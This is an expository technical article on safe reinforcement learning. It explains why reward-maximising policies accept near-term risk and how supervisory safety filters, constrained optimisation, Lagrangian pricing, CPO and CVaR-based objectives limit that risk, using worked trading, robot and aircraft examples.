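# Separating a Learned Policy from a Supervisory Risk Module

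## What the policy does and what the supervisor does

In machine learning and control engineering, some designers divide the choice of each action between two modules. The policy, a learned rule, proposes an action based on the total reward it could bring over time. The supervisor, a separate module, estimates the harm that could follow within the next few steps and changes the action if that estimate exceeds a limit. Engineers have used versions of this design in aircraft, robots and trading systems, and developers now apply it to software agents that run on language models.

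### Learning from reward

The policy usually comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program called the agent improves by trial and error. At each step, the agent receives a description of its situation, called the state, and takes an action. The situation then changes, and the agent receives a number called the reward. For a warehouse robot, the state might be its position, speed and battery charge, and the action might be a setting for its wheel motors. The reward might be a point for every parcel delivered, minus a small penalty for electricity use. The policy is the rule that turns states into actions. In most current systems it is a neural network, and training adjusts the network so that actions that led to more reward become more likely.

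Training aims at more than the next reward. Its target is the return, the sum of rewards over time with later ones discounted, which García and Fernández (2015), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning*, write as

$$R = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and $\gamma$, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. Each step of delay multiplies a reward's weight by $\gamma$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward of 100 ten steps from now counts for about 90, and one three hundred steps from now counts for about 5. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the nearer reward counts for about 35 and the distant one for almost nothing. A factor below 1 also keeps the sum finite when a task has no natural end.

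An action's outcome depends partly on chance, so the agent maximises the average of $R$ over the possible outcomes. García and Fernández call this criterion risk-neutral because it does not account for how widely $R$ varies around that average.

Learning would be slow if the agent had to wait until the end of a run to find out whether an early action was good. Many methods therefore train a critic alongside the policy. The critic predicts the return that will follow from a state or from a particular action in that state. After each step, the training procedure compares the critic's prediction with the reward received plus the discounted prediction for the new state. If that sum is higher than the original prediction, the action becomes more likely in future. *Taxonomy and Trends in Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Control Systems* (2025) describes this pairing, in which the policy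 is called the "actor", as the basis of many current algorithms. A critic can also learn to predict future harm, and some supervisors work this way.

The agent can discover a better action only by trying it. This is called exploration, and it is mostly random. The agent takes an arbitrary action a small fraction of the time, or the training procedure adds noise to the policy's output. García and Fernández observe that most exploration methods are "blind to the risk of actions". A random steering command is as likely at the edge of a loading dock as in the middle of an empty floor, and an ordinary agent typically repeats a bad action several times before learning to avoid it.

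### One pass through the loop

Suppose a trader at a bank earns a bonus on the year's profit, and a risk desk limits the trader's position so that a one-day price fall of 10 percent would cost the bank no more than $50,000. The trader holds 6,000 shares at $50 each and sends an order for 7,000 more. Each share would lose $5 on such a day, so all 13,000 shares could lose $65,000. The desk cuts the order to 4,000 shares, which brings the position to 10,000 and the possible loss to $50,000, and sends it to the exchange. The price moves, the trader has a new position and a new profit or loss, and the next round begins.

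In this example, the trader is the policy and the desk is the supervisor. The order for 7,000 shares is the proposed action, the order for 4,000 is the executed action, and the cut is an intervention. If the price later rises to $60, the same 10,000 shares could lose $60,000 in a day. That would be a violation, an event in which the system breaks its stated limit, even without a new order.

An automated system runs through the same steps, often many times a second. The policy reads the state and proposes an action. The supervisor uses the state and the proposal to estimate the exposure, compares it with the limit, and either passes the action unchanged or substitutes another. The system executes the resulting action, moves to a new state and produces a reward, and the learner stores the episode as training data. The reward comes from the executed action, which may differ from the one the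 policy proposed, much as the trader who ordered 7,000 shares collects the profit on 4,000. Training methods differ in how they handle this mismatch.

The policy and the supervisor need different information. The policy needs states and rewards, but with common "model-free" methods it needs no explicit model of the system, and it may never receive the limit as an input. The supervisor needs the state, the proposed action, the limit, and a way to predict where the action leads. It can work without the reward or any knowledge of the policy's inner workings, so engineers can retrain or replace the policy without verifying the supervisor again. In *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, a tutorial focused largely on aircraft and spacecraft, Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) give the supervisor two aims in strict order of priority. The first is to keep the system inside its limits, and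 the second is to keep the executed action as close to the proposed one as the first aim allows.

Hobbs and colleagues open with a case in which a human pilot filled the role of the policy. In May 2016, a student pilot passed out in an F-16 over Arizona while turning at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The jet fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The Auto GCAS system, which had been installed on F-16s for less than two years, detected the coming collision, rolled the wings level and pulled up less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

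The designers of that system ranked the second aim, to interfere as little as possible, above preventing collisions and below only doing no harm. This ranking proved critical to acceptance. One pilot said that pilots would probably switch the system off after a single false pull-up. To find out how late the system could act, researchers in 1995 had pilots dive at the ground and recover when they no longer felt comfortable. Based on the results, the designers decided that a recovery would not count as a nuisance if it started with less than 1.5 seconds to spare.

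### Exposure now and variability over a run

Short-term exposure is the loss or harm that could follow within the next few steps from the current state and action. The variability of results over a whole run is measured afterward, from the record of that run or from the spread across many runs.

The variation in a trader's past returns can be a poor guide to how much the trader could lose. A trader who sells insurance against market crashes collects a steady premium and has a smooth record in a year without a crash, even though a crash on any day of that year could have cost more than all the premiums combined. Another trader makes small bets that win and lose at random, so the record is uneven, but no single day could have cost more than $2,000. A supervisor that judged the traders by their records would restrain the second, although the first is taking the greater risk.

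*Combining Reinforcement Learning and Barrier Functions for Adaptive Risk Management* (Li, Huang and Tam, 2023) distinguishes short-term from long-term risk in its trading system, RiPO. The system computes short-term risk from the portfolio's current holdings and how those assets have moved together over recent days, plus a term for the market as a whole. The paper defines long-term risk as the variance of the strategy's daily returns over the entire trading period. The short-term figure still depends on past data, so it measures exposure only to the extent that the coming days resemble the recent ones.

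How many steps "the next few" should cover depends on how quickly the system can get out of danger. *Human-AI Safety* (2024) identifies the basic problem of safety-critical control as actions that break no limit today but lead to states where failure is unavoidable. Suppose the trader's stock is so thinly traded that the bank can sell only 1,000 shares a day, and the company will report its earnings in three days, when a fall of 30 percent becomes plausible. The position of 10,000 shares passes the desk's one-day test this morning. Whatever orders the trader sends, the bank will still hold at least 7,000 shares when the report comes out, and could lose $105,000. A supervisor that looks only one day ahead would detect this risk too late for the bank to sell the shares.

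### Origins in control engineering and machine learning

Lui Sha's *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001) describes the Simplex architecture, the best-known ancestor of this split. Crenshaw (2008) summarises it as a switch between a high-assurance subsystem and a high-performance one. Sha's *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (2008) explains the principle with a sorting program. Engineers have a slow sorting routine that they have proved correct and a fast one that nobody can verify. They let the fast routine rearrange the list, with a guard that stops it from adding, deleting or altering items, and then check whether the output is in order, which takes little time. If the check fails or the fast routine overruns its deadline, the slow routine sorts the list instead, so the result is always correct and usually fast.

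Physical control is harder, since often nobody can tell whether a command is the right one. Sha's answer is to check the state it would lead to. If a command might take the system outside the region where the simple controller can keep it stable, the architecture rejects the command, and otherwise gives it the benefit of the doubt. *A Universal Framework for Generalized Run Time Assurance with JAX Automatic Differentiation* (2022) puts the rule in a form equivalent to

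$$a_{\text{executed}} = \begin{cases} a_{\text{proposed}} & \text{if the predicted next state is safe} \\ a_{\text{fallback}} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The fallback action comes from a fallback policy, a simple controller designed only to keep the system out of danger or return it to safety. "Safe" means that this controller could still take over from the next state and avoid a violation.

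Sha's real examples show that the scheme assumes little about the component it guards. After surgery, a patient may press a button to get more morphine from a pump. Nobody can verify the patient's behavior, but the pump as a whole has to be safe. The Boeing 777 has a sophisticated controller written for that aircraft and a secondary controller based on the 747's control laws, which had by then been in service for more than 25 years. While the sophisticated controller is flying the aircraft, the aircraft should stay within the range of flight that the secondary one can handle.

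Simplex remains in use partly because it requires little computation. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) favours it for time-sensitive systems with limited computing power, where solving an optimisation problem or predicting whole sets of future states at every step is too demanding. Hobbs and colleagues warn against adding a supervisor by default, because it adds parts that can fail and gives attackers more targets. Where a simple controller can do the whole task, they advise using it alone.

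Machine learning researchers reached the same idea in a different way. García and Fernández's survey divides safe reinforcement learning into methods that change the objective and methods that change exploration. A changed objective may maximise the worst-case return, subtract a measure of risk from the return, or maximise the return subject to a constraint. The survey illustrates the worst-case objective with an example from Matthias Heger, in which one policy has an average return of $311 + 2\gamma$ and another $310 + 2\gamma$. Maximising the average return favours the first policy. Its worst-case return is only $44 + 2\gamma$, while the second policy's is still $310 + 2\gamma$, so maximising the worst-case return favours the second.

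Methods that change exploration leave the objective unchanged. They may give the agent prior knowledge or demonstrations to start from, weight its random choices by a risk measure, or provide a human or automatic teacher that supplies actions when needed. The supervisor most resembles this teacher, but exploration is part of learning, and a supervisor can stay in place long after learning has stopped. Hobbs and colleagues make a slightly different distinction, between changing the objective and running a supervisor during training. They favour the supervisor, arguing that designers struggle to set the weight of a safety term in the reward and that no weight guarantees safe operation after training.

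### One idea, several names and promises

Engineers have reinvented the supervisor so often that Hobbs and colleagues list nine other names for it and its applications, including "sandboxing" and "emergency braking". "Safety filter" is the usual term in control engineering. "Shield" is common for a supervisor that acts during reinforcement learning, but the terms overlap. *SEO* (2023), a paper on neural controllers for driving, gives a "controller shield" as an example of a safety filter. Li and colleagues call theirs a "risk controller". *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026) compares three methods with separate names and literatures as variants of a single filter.

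Readers can infer little from the names about what a given supervisor guarantees. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) sorts safe learning methods by the strength of their safety claims. With soft constraints, the agent may try any action, but it usually settles on safer behaviour after enough training. Methods with probabilistic guarantees restrict actions according to an estimated chance of harm, and occasionally let an unsafe one through. Hard guarantees rule out violations during both training and use. A supervisor with a hard guarantee may reject a safe action, but it must never accept an unsafe one.

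That promise depends on a model that covers every relevant way the system and its surroundings can behave. Krasowski and colleagues consider provable methods inapplicable without such a model, and Hobbs and colleagues add that a large enough gap between the model and reality voids the guarantee. The stated limit can also cover less than it seems to. In driving, for instance, designers often exclude unavoidable collisions caused by other road users. No model of financial markets is close to complete. Overnight news can make the trader's stock open 30 percent lower, and 10,000 shares then lose $150,000 even though the desk applied its rule correctly to every order. Li and colleagues therefore promise only smaller losses and a lower maximum drawdown (the largest percentage fall of a portfolio from an earlier peak), not absolute control.

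## Why a policy trained on total reward accepts near-term risk

A policy trained to maximise its average return may take dangerous actions for several unrelated reasons. Sometimes the risk is worth taking by the standard its designers chose, so training has worked as intended. In other cases, the training data held too few accidents, conditions changed after training, or the designers left a safety limit out of the reward. A remedy for one cause may not work for another.

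### A safe action and a risky one

Suppose an agent faces the same choice at every step. The safe action earns 1. The risky action earns 1.5 but carries a 0.5 percent chance of a crash that costs 50, after which the agent carries on. With a discount factor of 0.99, a reward of 1 at every step adds up to $1/(1-0.99) = 100$, so always choosing the safe action is worth 100. The risky action earns an average of

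$$1.5 - 0.005 \times 50 = 1.25$$

per step, so always choosing it is worth 125. An agent that maximises the average return will choose it every time.

If the agent takes the risky action at every step, the chance of at least one crash within 20 steps is $1 - 0.995^{20}$, or about 9.5 percent. A supervisor that capped this chance at 5 percent would let the agent take the risky action at most ten times in any 20 steps.

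The agent's calculation already includes the crashes. One happens every 200 steps on average, and over 200 steps the extra half point per step adds up to 100 points, twice the penalty for a crash. *Extreme Risk Mitigation in Reinforcement Learning using Extreme Value Theory* (2023) describes the same tradeoff between frequent small gains and a rare large loss for a car on a highway. Driving faster earns more reward because the car arrives sooner, and a slippery road only rarely leads to disaster.

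### Why discounting is not the cause

Discounting gives a loss within the next few steps more weight than a distant one, so it does not explain why the policy accepts near-term risk. In the example, the discount factor multiplies the averages of 1 and 1.25 by the same number, so the risky action has the higher average at any setting.

Discounting does matter when the cost of a crash is the reward the agent would have earned afterward. Suppose a crash ends the run and costs nothing else. The value $V$ of always taking the risky action is then 1.5 now plus the discounted value of continuing, which happens with probability 0.995:

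$$V = 1.5 + 0.99 \times 0.995 \times V, \qquad V \approx 100.3$$

This is still slightly more than the safe action's 100. Most of the lost reward is in the distant future, so the higher the discount factor, the more it counts.

| Discount factor | Always safe | Risky, crash costs 50 | Risky, crash ends the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 12.5 | 14.4 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 125 | 100.3 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 1,250 | 250.2 |

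Raising the factor therefore works for crashes that end the run, and in this example any value above about 0.9901 is enough. It does not help with a crash that carries a penalty of 50 and lets the agent continue.

### An average can hide the typical run

Training maximises the average return over many possible runs, but a single machine or fund gets only one run. *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (Baumann, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with a delivery robot that earns 100 points per delivery and loses one point per time step. A direct route takes 10 steps but passes through a crowd, where someone has a 1 percent chance of destroying the robot on each trip. A detour takes 20 steps and is safe. The direct route averages about 89 points per trip and the detour 80. But a robot that always takes the direct route has only a 37 percent chance of surviving 100 trips.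 On average, it earns about 8,900 points before it is destroyed, a total that a robot on the detour passes on its 112th trip.

The average can be misleading even when nothing is destroyed. In another of their examples, an agent starts with 100 and bets all or part of its money on repeated tosses of a fair coin. Heads adds 50 percent to the stake and tails takes away 40 percent. Betting everything raises the average wealth by 5 percent per round, so it maximises the expected return. After two rounds the four equally likely results are 225, 90, 90 and 36. Their average is 110.25, but only one of them is above 100. After 100 rounds the average is about 13,000 while the median is about 0.5, because a few enormous fortunes raise the average. Betting a quarter of the money each time would make the typical fortune grow by about 0.6 percent per round.

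Baumann and colleagues also report results for agents trained on this game with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used learning algorithm. These agents lost less than they would have by betting everything, but they still ended with less than they started with.

The same disregard for the spread of outcomes occurs in investment. Coache and Jaimungal (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning with Dynamic Convex Risk Measures*, note that a strategy that maximises a portfolio's expected final return concentrates on the assets with the highest returns, regardless of their risks.

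### Accidents missing from the training data

So far the agent has known the true odds, but in practice it has to estimate them from experience, which may include no accidents. If a crash instead has a 1 in 10,000 chance per step and a penalty of 10,000, the risky action's average reward is $1.5 - 1 = 0.5$ per step. This is less than the safe action's reward, so even an agent that maximizes only average reward should avoid the risky action. But an agent that tries it 1,000 times has a 90 percent chance of seeing no crash, in which case its critic will estimate the action's reward at 1.5. If the agent sees one crash in those 1,000 tries, the estimate drops to −8.5, far below the true average of 0.5.

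A policy that takes the risky action for this reason is failing to maximize total reward, and more data would correct the error, but the amount needed can be impractical. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018) argues that any method based on plain random sampling, which it estimated as perhaps 99 percent of the reinforcement learning literature at the time, will not give the necessary guarantees for systems that must almost never fail. *Extreme Risk Mitigation* adds that methods that learn the whole range of possible returns are weakest at the extreme where disasters occur.

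### Conditions that change after training

The estimate can also be right when training ends and wrong a month later. In the original example, the risky action is the better choice as long as the crash chance stays below 1 percent per step. If that chance rises from 0.5 to 2 percent after training, a policy that has stopped learning will keep taking the risky action, even though its average reward falls to 0.5 per step and the chance of a crash within 20 steps rises from 9.5 to 33 percent.

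Such changes can come from other agents as well as from the physical world. Baumann and colleagues point out that when several agents learn at once, each faces shifting conditions because the others keep changing their behavior. Traders who copy or exploit one another's strategies face such conditions.

*Risk-averse policy optimization via risk-neutral policy optimization* (Bisi, Santambrogio and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes uncertainty due to imperfect knowledge of the environment from randomness that remains even with perfect knowledge. Objectives that penalise risk address the randomness. An agent trained with such an objective has no particular protection if it estimates the chance of a crash at 0.5 percent and the true chance is 2 percent.

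### Limits missing from the reward

A policy may also break a limit because nothing in its training penalised doing so. The trader's bonus depends only on the year's profit, so holding a position that could lose $65,000 in a day does not reduce the bonus unless the price falls.

*Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) tested this with simulated robots rewarded for running in a wide circle. The safe region was narrower than the circle but had no walls, so leaving it had no physical effect. A standard algorithm trained without the constraint to stay inside learned to run outside the region. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026), a supervisor prevented every violation at the end of training, but the policy it supervised was still unsafe.

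### Putting a price on crashes

The simplest remedy is to penalize crashes in the reward. This and the other changes to the objective have two advantages over a supervisor. The policy can learn from sampled runs alone, without a model that predicts where an action leads. It can also trade risk against reward by degrees, which suits tasks where a small chance of harm is acceptable in return for enough reward.

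If the designers in the example raise the crash penalty from 50 to a larger number $L$, the risky action earns an average of $1.5 - 0.005L$ per step, which beats the safe action exactly when $L$ is below 100. At 99 the agent takes the risky action at every step, and at 101 it never does. No penalty in this range makes the agent take the risky action only some of the time.

The same abruptness can appear in real tasks, which offer more than two choices. In a version of the circle task with a simulated four-legged robot, Achiam and colleagues subtracted a fixed multiple of the safety cost from the reward. With a multiple of 1, the robot pursued the reward and incurred massive safety costs, while with a multiple of 5 it minimised the cost and never learned to earn any reward.

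A penalty that grows faster than the violation gives finer control. Di Castro, Oren and Mannor (2019), in *Practical Risk Measures in Reinforcement Learning*, use an objective of the form

$$J - \lambda \,\big(\max(0,\, R - D)\big)^2$$

where $J$ is the average return, $R$ a measure of risk, $D$ the permitted level and $\lambda$ the weight of the penalty. Risk below $D$ costs nothing, and each further bit of risk above it costs more than the last. Suppose the designers of the example measure risk as crashes per 100 steps, permit 0.2, and apply this penalty to the average reward per step. The best share of risky actions is then $0.4 + 0.5/\lambda$. It is 50 percent at a weight of 5 and 41 percent at a weight of 50, and it approaches 40 percent as the weight grows.

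*Cautious Reinforcement Learning via Distributional Risk in the Dual Domain* (Zhang, Bedi and colleagues, 2020) penalises a policy based on the share of time it spends in each state. One version requires the agent to stay in a safe region for more than a chosen fraction of the time, and the penalty grows without limit as the agent's time there falls toward that minimum. Another penalises the time spent in whichever dangerous region the agent visits most. In both, a single coefficient weights caution against average reward.

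### A budget for average harm

Instead of guessing a price, designers can state a budget and let training find the price. The usual framework is the constrained Markov decision process. A Markov decision process is the standard mathematical description of states, actions, chances and rewards. The constrained version adds a cost $C$, separate from the reward, and a limit $d$ on its average discounted total. Training looks for the policy $\pi$ that solves

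$$\max_\pi J(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t C_t\right] \le d$$

Achiam and colleagues argue that stating a reward and a constraint is often more convenient than producing the right behavior through the reward alone. Adding the constraint also directly addresses a limit missing from the reward.

Suppose the designers permit crashes on at most 0.2 percent of steps. The discounted number of crashes can then be at most $0.002 \times 100 = 0.2$, but always taking the risky action would give 0.5. The best policy within the limit takes the risky action 40 percent of the time and the safe action otherwise. It crashes on exactly 0.2 percent of steps and has a value of 110, compared with 100 for always taking the safe action and 125 for always taking the risky one.

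This policy meets its budget but does not limit short-term exposure. Each risky action still carries a 0.5 percent chance of a crash. Because the budget applies to the average, the agent may also bunch its risky steps together. Over 20 risky steps in a row, the chance of a crash is 9.5 percent, the same as for the agent with no budget.

For some systems this is acceptable. A delivery company may care how many parcels are dented each year but not when. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) objects to using the framework when a single failure would be catastrophic, because a policy can satisfy the average and still fail disastrously on a rare run. The paper requires a failure probability of exactly zero, which it describes as the limiting case of a zero budget. An agent that discovers costs only by incurring them cannot keep to that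 budget while it learns.

### Finding the price automatically

Most methods for constrained problems use a Lagrange multiplier, an adjustable price $\lambda$ on each unit of cost. The agent maximises $J(\pi) - \lambda J_C(\pi)$, and the training procedure changes the price according to how the agent's cost compares with the budget:

$$\lambda_{k+1} = \max\big(0,\ \lambda_k + \beta\,(J_C(\pi_k) - d)\big)$$

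Here $k$ counts the updates and $\beta$ sets their size. The penalty weight rises while the agent is over budget and falls while it is under. Theoretical support for this approach comes from a proof by Paternain and colleagues, cited in *Learned Lyapunov Shielding for Adaptive Control* (2026), that under mild conditions the penalized problem has the same optimal value as the original constrained one.

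Training may not approach the solution smoothly, as the example shows. The crash already carries a penalty of 50, and the choice flips at a total of 100, so the critical added penalty is 50. Suppose the added penalty starts at zero with $\beta = 10$, and the agent finds its best policy between updates. At first the agent always takes the risky action, which puts it 0.3 over budget and raises the added penalty by 3 per update. The added penalty takes 17 updates to pass 50, and until then the agent crashes two and a half times as often as the budget permits. The agent then switches to the safe action, and the added penalty falls until the agent switches back. Over many updates, the share of risky steps averages 40 percent, although the policy at any one update usually takes the risky action at every step or at none.

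Achiam and colleagues saw a milder version of this. Policies trained with the multiplier usually met the limit eventually but went above or below it during training. The four-legged robot stayed roughly within its limit until about the 350th update, when it learned to run and its constraint cost rose faster than the multiplier could adjust. In simpler tasks, the researchers tried starting the multiplier at 1,000, which kept the agent within the limit but could substantially reduce its reward.

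The multiplier can change as abruptly as the agent's choice. *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that for a fixed policy, the exact solution for the multiplier jumps from zero to its maximum as the cost crosses the budget, even when the cost estimate is perfect. The paper adds a quadratic term that makes the change continuous. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) treats training as a system to regulate and updates the multiplier with a controller that estimates and compensates for disturbances. This reduced the oscillation in simulated tasks.

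Even with smoother training, the agent still takes time to learn what is too dangerous. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends Lagrangian methods for limits on expected cost but warns that a policy may break the limit while the multiplier is adapting. It adds that physical systems often still need safeguards during training and use.

### Constrained Policy Optimization

Achiam and colleagues designed their own method, Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), to keep every intermediate policy close to the limit. CPO works out a fresh price at each update, so there is no old price that has to catch up. Each update has four steps:

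1. The agent runs its current policy and records rewards and costs.
2. From these records, the algorithm estimates how a small change to the policy would affect the return and the cost.
3. It picks the change that promises the largest gain in return while keeping the estimated cost within the limit. The new policy's action probabilities must also stay close to the old ones, because the estimates are reliable only nearby.
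4. It checks the result against the recorded data and shrinks the change if the estimates no longer hold.

If no permitted change would bring the cost within the limit, the algorithm ignores the reward for that update and only reduces the cost.

The method comes with a bound on how far a new policy can exceed the limit when the old one was within reach of it:

$$J_C(\pi_{k+1}) \le d + \frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

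The step size $\delta$ limits the average difference between the old and new policies. The term $\epsilon$ is the largest change in expected cost, over all states, from choosing one action with the new policy and then returning to the old one. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\delta = 0.01$, the bound multiplies $\epsilon$ by about 1,400. In the example, a permitted update could raise the share of risky actions from 40 to 47 percent, making $\epsilon$ equal to 0.00035. The bound then allows a discounted cost of about 0.69, more than the 0.5 from taking the risky action at every step.

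In practice CPO did much better than its bound. The researchers tested it on a simple moving point, the four-legged robot and a simulated humanoid, using the circle task and a task where the agent collects apples and avoids bombs. CPO kept the cost close to the limit in every test, and almost exactly on it for the moving point, with no loss of return compared with the multiplier method.

Part of this success came from a safety margin that resembles a supervisor's risk estimate. In most of the tasks, the researchers trained a model to predict the chance of entering an unsafe state within a fixed number of steps, and added that prediction to the cost. The agent was therefore penalized for approaching unsafe states as well as for being in them. The researchers used the prediction only in training, and nothing checked the finished policy's actions.

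Budgets also help little when harm is so rare that the training data contain no examples of it. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* notes that these methods suit situations where the agent observes costs frequently. If a batch of runs contains no crash, the estimated cost is zero, and every policy appears to be within budget.

### Maximising the worst outcomes

With a limit on average cost, the policy is still trained to maximize average return. Risk-sensitive objectives replace average return with a measure that depends on how severe the bad outcomes are.

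Banks have long used value at risk, the result that separates the worst few percent of outcomes from the rest. In the original example, the safe action always earns a total of 20 over 20 steps, without discounting. The risky action earns 30 if there is no crash and at most −20 if there is one, for an average of 25. The chance of a crash is 9.5 percent, so the worst 10 percent of outcomes includes all the crashes and a few runs without one. The 10 percent value at risk is therefore 30, which makes the risky action look better than the safe one. Bisi and colleagues criticize this measure in general for not accounting for losses beyond its threshold.

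Conditional value at risk (CVaR), also known as expected shortfall, is the average of the outcomes on the bad side of that boundary. Luo and Delage (2026), in *Actor-Critic Algorithm for Dynamic Expectile and CVaR*, define it for a random return $X$ and a fraction $\alpha$ as

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha[X] = \max_y \left( y - \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\, y - X)\big] \right)$$

The $y$ that gives the maximum is the value at risk. The worst 10 percent of runs average −20 for the risky action and 20 for the safe one, so an agent that maximises CVaR at this level chooses the safe action. A smaller fraction makes the agent more cautious, because CVaR equals the ordinary average at 100 percent and approaches the worst case as the fraction shrinks. In this example, the agent prefers the safe action below 50 percent and the risky action above it.

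An agent can maximise CVaR with an ordinary learning algorithm if its state includes a record of past losses. Bisi and colleagues add the running total of discounted cost and the current discount weight to the state. The agent receives a single cost at the end of the run, which counts only the part of the total above a threshold. After each batch of runs, the method resets the threshold to the value at risk and passes the modified data to any standard algorithm. The same procedure works for several other risk measures, including the average cost plus a multiple of its variance.

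### Plans that change halfway

The running total is necessary because the best action under CVaR can depend on what has already happened. Suppose a trader's morning trade is equally likely to win or lose $100. After lunch, the trader can make a second bet that is equally likely to win $30 or lose $20. The trader wants to maximise the average of the worst half of outcomes.

When the trader plans in the morning, the worst half of outcomes is the days when the first trade loses. Without the second bet, those days end at −$100. With it, they end at −$70 or −$120, for an average of −$95. The trader therefore plans to take the second bet after a bad morning. But if the morning goes badly and the trader applies the same rule again after lunch, the worst half of the remaining outcomes is a loss of $20 with the bet and zero without it, so the trader refuses the bet.

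Coache and Jaimungal call such plans time-inconsistent. An agent can stick to the morning plan if its state includes the running total. Han, Liu and Yu (2025) use this approach for a wide class of risk measures in *Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning Based on Convex Scoring Functions* and apply it to trading. *Insights on Time-consistent Deep Hedging under Elicitable Dynamic Risk Measures* (2026) cites a result by Godin that such a plan is consistent if the fraction used for CVaR may change over time. In this example, the fraction would be 100 percent after a bad morning, so the trader would judge the second bet by its plain average.

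The alternative is a dynamic risk measure, which assesses risk anew at each step. If $\rho$ is a risk measure such as CVaR, the objective is

$$\rho\Big(r_0 + \gamma\,\rho\big(r_1 + \gamma\,\rho(r_2 + \dots)\big)\Big)$$

The agent first evaluates the risk from tomorrow onward, then treats that risk as part of today's uncertain outcome. This removes the conflict between the agent's earlier plan and its later choice, and the agent no longer needs a record of past losses. It also brings the objective closer to measuring short-term exposure, because each action has to be worth its risk when the agent takes it.

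The resulting numbers can be hard to interpret. In the original example with the fraction set at 5 percent, the worst 5 percent of outcomes at each step includes every crash, so the chance of a crash within that group is 10 percent. The risky action's value per step becomes $1.5 - 0.1 \times 50 = -3.5$, and its total value is −350. The agent in effect plans as if crashes were 20 times as frequent as they really are at every step. *Provably Efficient Risk-Sensitive Offline Reinforcement Learning via Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2026) finds dynamic objectives less interpretable in general, and potentially too aggressive in some cases and too conservative in others, because they do not account for how results at different steps vary together. A popular group of methods, which apply CVaR to learned distributions of returns, also fails to find the best policy for either the whole-run objective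 or the dynamic one, according to work by Lim and Malik cited in *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity* (2026).

### Recent results with risk-sensitive training

When the training data includes the danger, these objectives can produce the intended caution without a model. Luo and Delage built an algorithm for two dynamic risk measures, CVaR and the expectile, which weights shortfalls more heavily than surpluses. In one test, the shortest route through a maze crossed a square whose reward averaged the same as an ordinary step but could be anywhere from −20 to 20. In another, a walker could slip off a cliff if it stayed near the edge. Both versions of the algorithm learned the longer, safer route in both tests, faster than an earlier risk-averse method.

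Results on harder tasks were more mixed. In a simulated moon landing, the researchers added random rewards and penalties, averaging zero, to the right half of the landing area. The expectile version spent more time in the half without them than an ordinary agent did, and its worst landings were better. The CVaR version also favored that half, but it performed slightly worse than the ordinary agent and was difficult to tune. Both versions performed worse when the researchers made them too cautious. Luo and Delage suggest that an overly risk-averse agent may explore too little to improve.

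Focusing on the worst outcomes also makes the shortage of accidents in the data more serious. If an agent maximises the average of the worst 1 percent of runs, only ten runs in a batch of 1,000 count. *Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning* (Pérez Mendoza and Godin, 2026) uses extreme value theory to estimate very bad outcomes from moderately bad ones. The method fits a standard curve to all losses above a threshold and calculates the extreme average from that curve. A low threshold supplies more data but may include losses that do not follow the curve, so the method tests the fit and uses the raw average if no threshold passes.

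The method was tested on hedging, using a neural network that learns to trade to offset the losses on a financial contract. In normal conditions, its trades resembled those of a network trained on the raw worst-case average. In simulated extreme markets, it lost less than that network, whatever the size of the training sample. The improvement depends on moderately bad losses being a guide to extreme ones, and they may not be if the worst events have a different cause.

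### Risk that depends on the present state

An agent's returns can vary little even when disaster is close, as with a trader who sells crash insurance. Di Castro and colleagues show this with a gambler who bets a dollar at a time on a fair coin and has to stop when the money runs out. They define risk as the chance of going bankrupt within the next $k$ bets.

Over the next three bets, variance and CVaR both rank a gambler with $10 as riskier than one with $1, even though only the gambler with $1 can go bankrupt, with a probability of 62.5 percent. The gambler with $1 can lose at most $1 and often stops playing after the first bet, so the variance of the result is 2. For the gambler with $10, the variance is 3, and the loss in the worst eighth of cases is $3.

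Designers could fix this by adding a large enough penalty for bankruptcy, if they knew in advance how large it should be. Di Castro and colleagues instead fit a risk function to example states with known probabilities of bankruptcy. Their proposed design has a second critic that learns to estimate risk alongside the one that estimates return. When the estimated risk exceeds the permitted level, training shifts the policy toward less risky actions.

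## How a supervisor estimates short-term risk

A supervisor has to predict where an action will lead, because a system can be within its limits but already certain to exceed them. Suppose a vehicle is 0.6 m along a track with a limit at 1 m, moving at 1 m/s, and can brake at no more than 1 m/s². Under full braking, stopping from speed $v$ takes a distance of $v^2/2$, which is 0.5 m here, so the vehicle will pass the limit by at least 0.1 m. A supervisor that compared only the present position with the limit would calculate a margin of 0.4 m.

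### The safe set

While the vehicle is moving toward the limit, full braking stops it in time if its position $p$ and speed $v$ satisfy

$$p + \frac{v^2}{2} \le 1$$

The states that meet this condition form the safe set, from which some sequence of actions can avoid a violation for all future time. At 1 m/s, the vehicle is in the set only up to 0.5 m. At 0.6 m, it is in the set only at speeds up to about 0.89 m/s. The trader had likewise left the safe set, because the bank could not sell the thinly traded stock fast enough.

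Once a supervisor has the safe set, it only needs to check one step ahead. Oh and colleagues call an action safe if every possible next state lies in the largest safe set. Each of those states offers another safe action, so the supervisor can repeat the test indefinitely.

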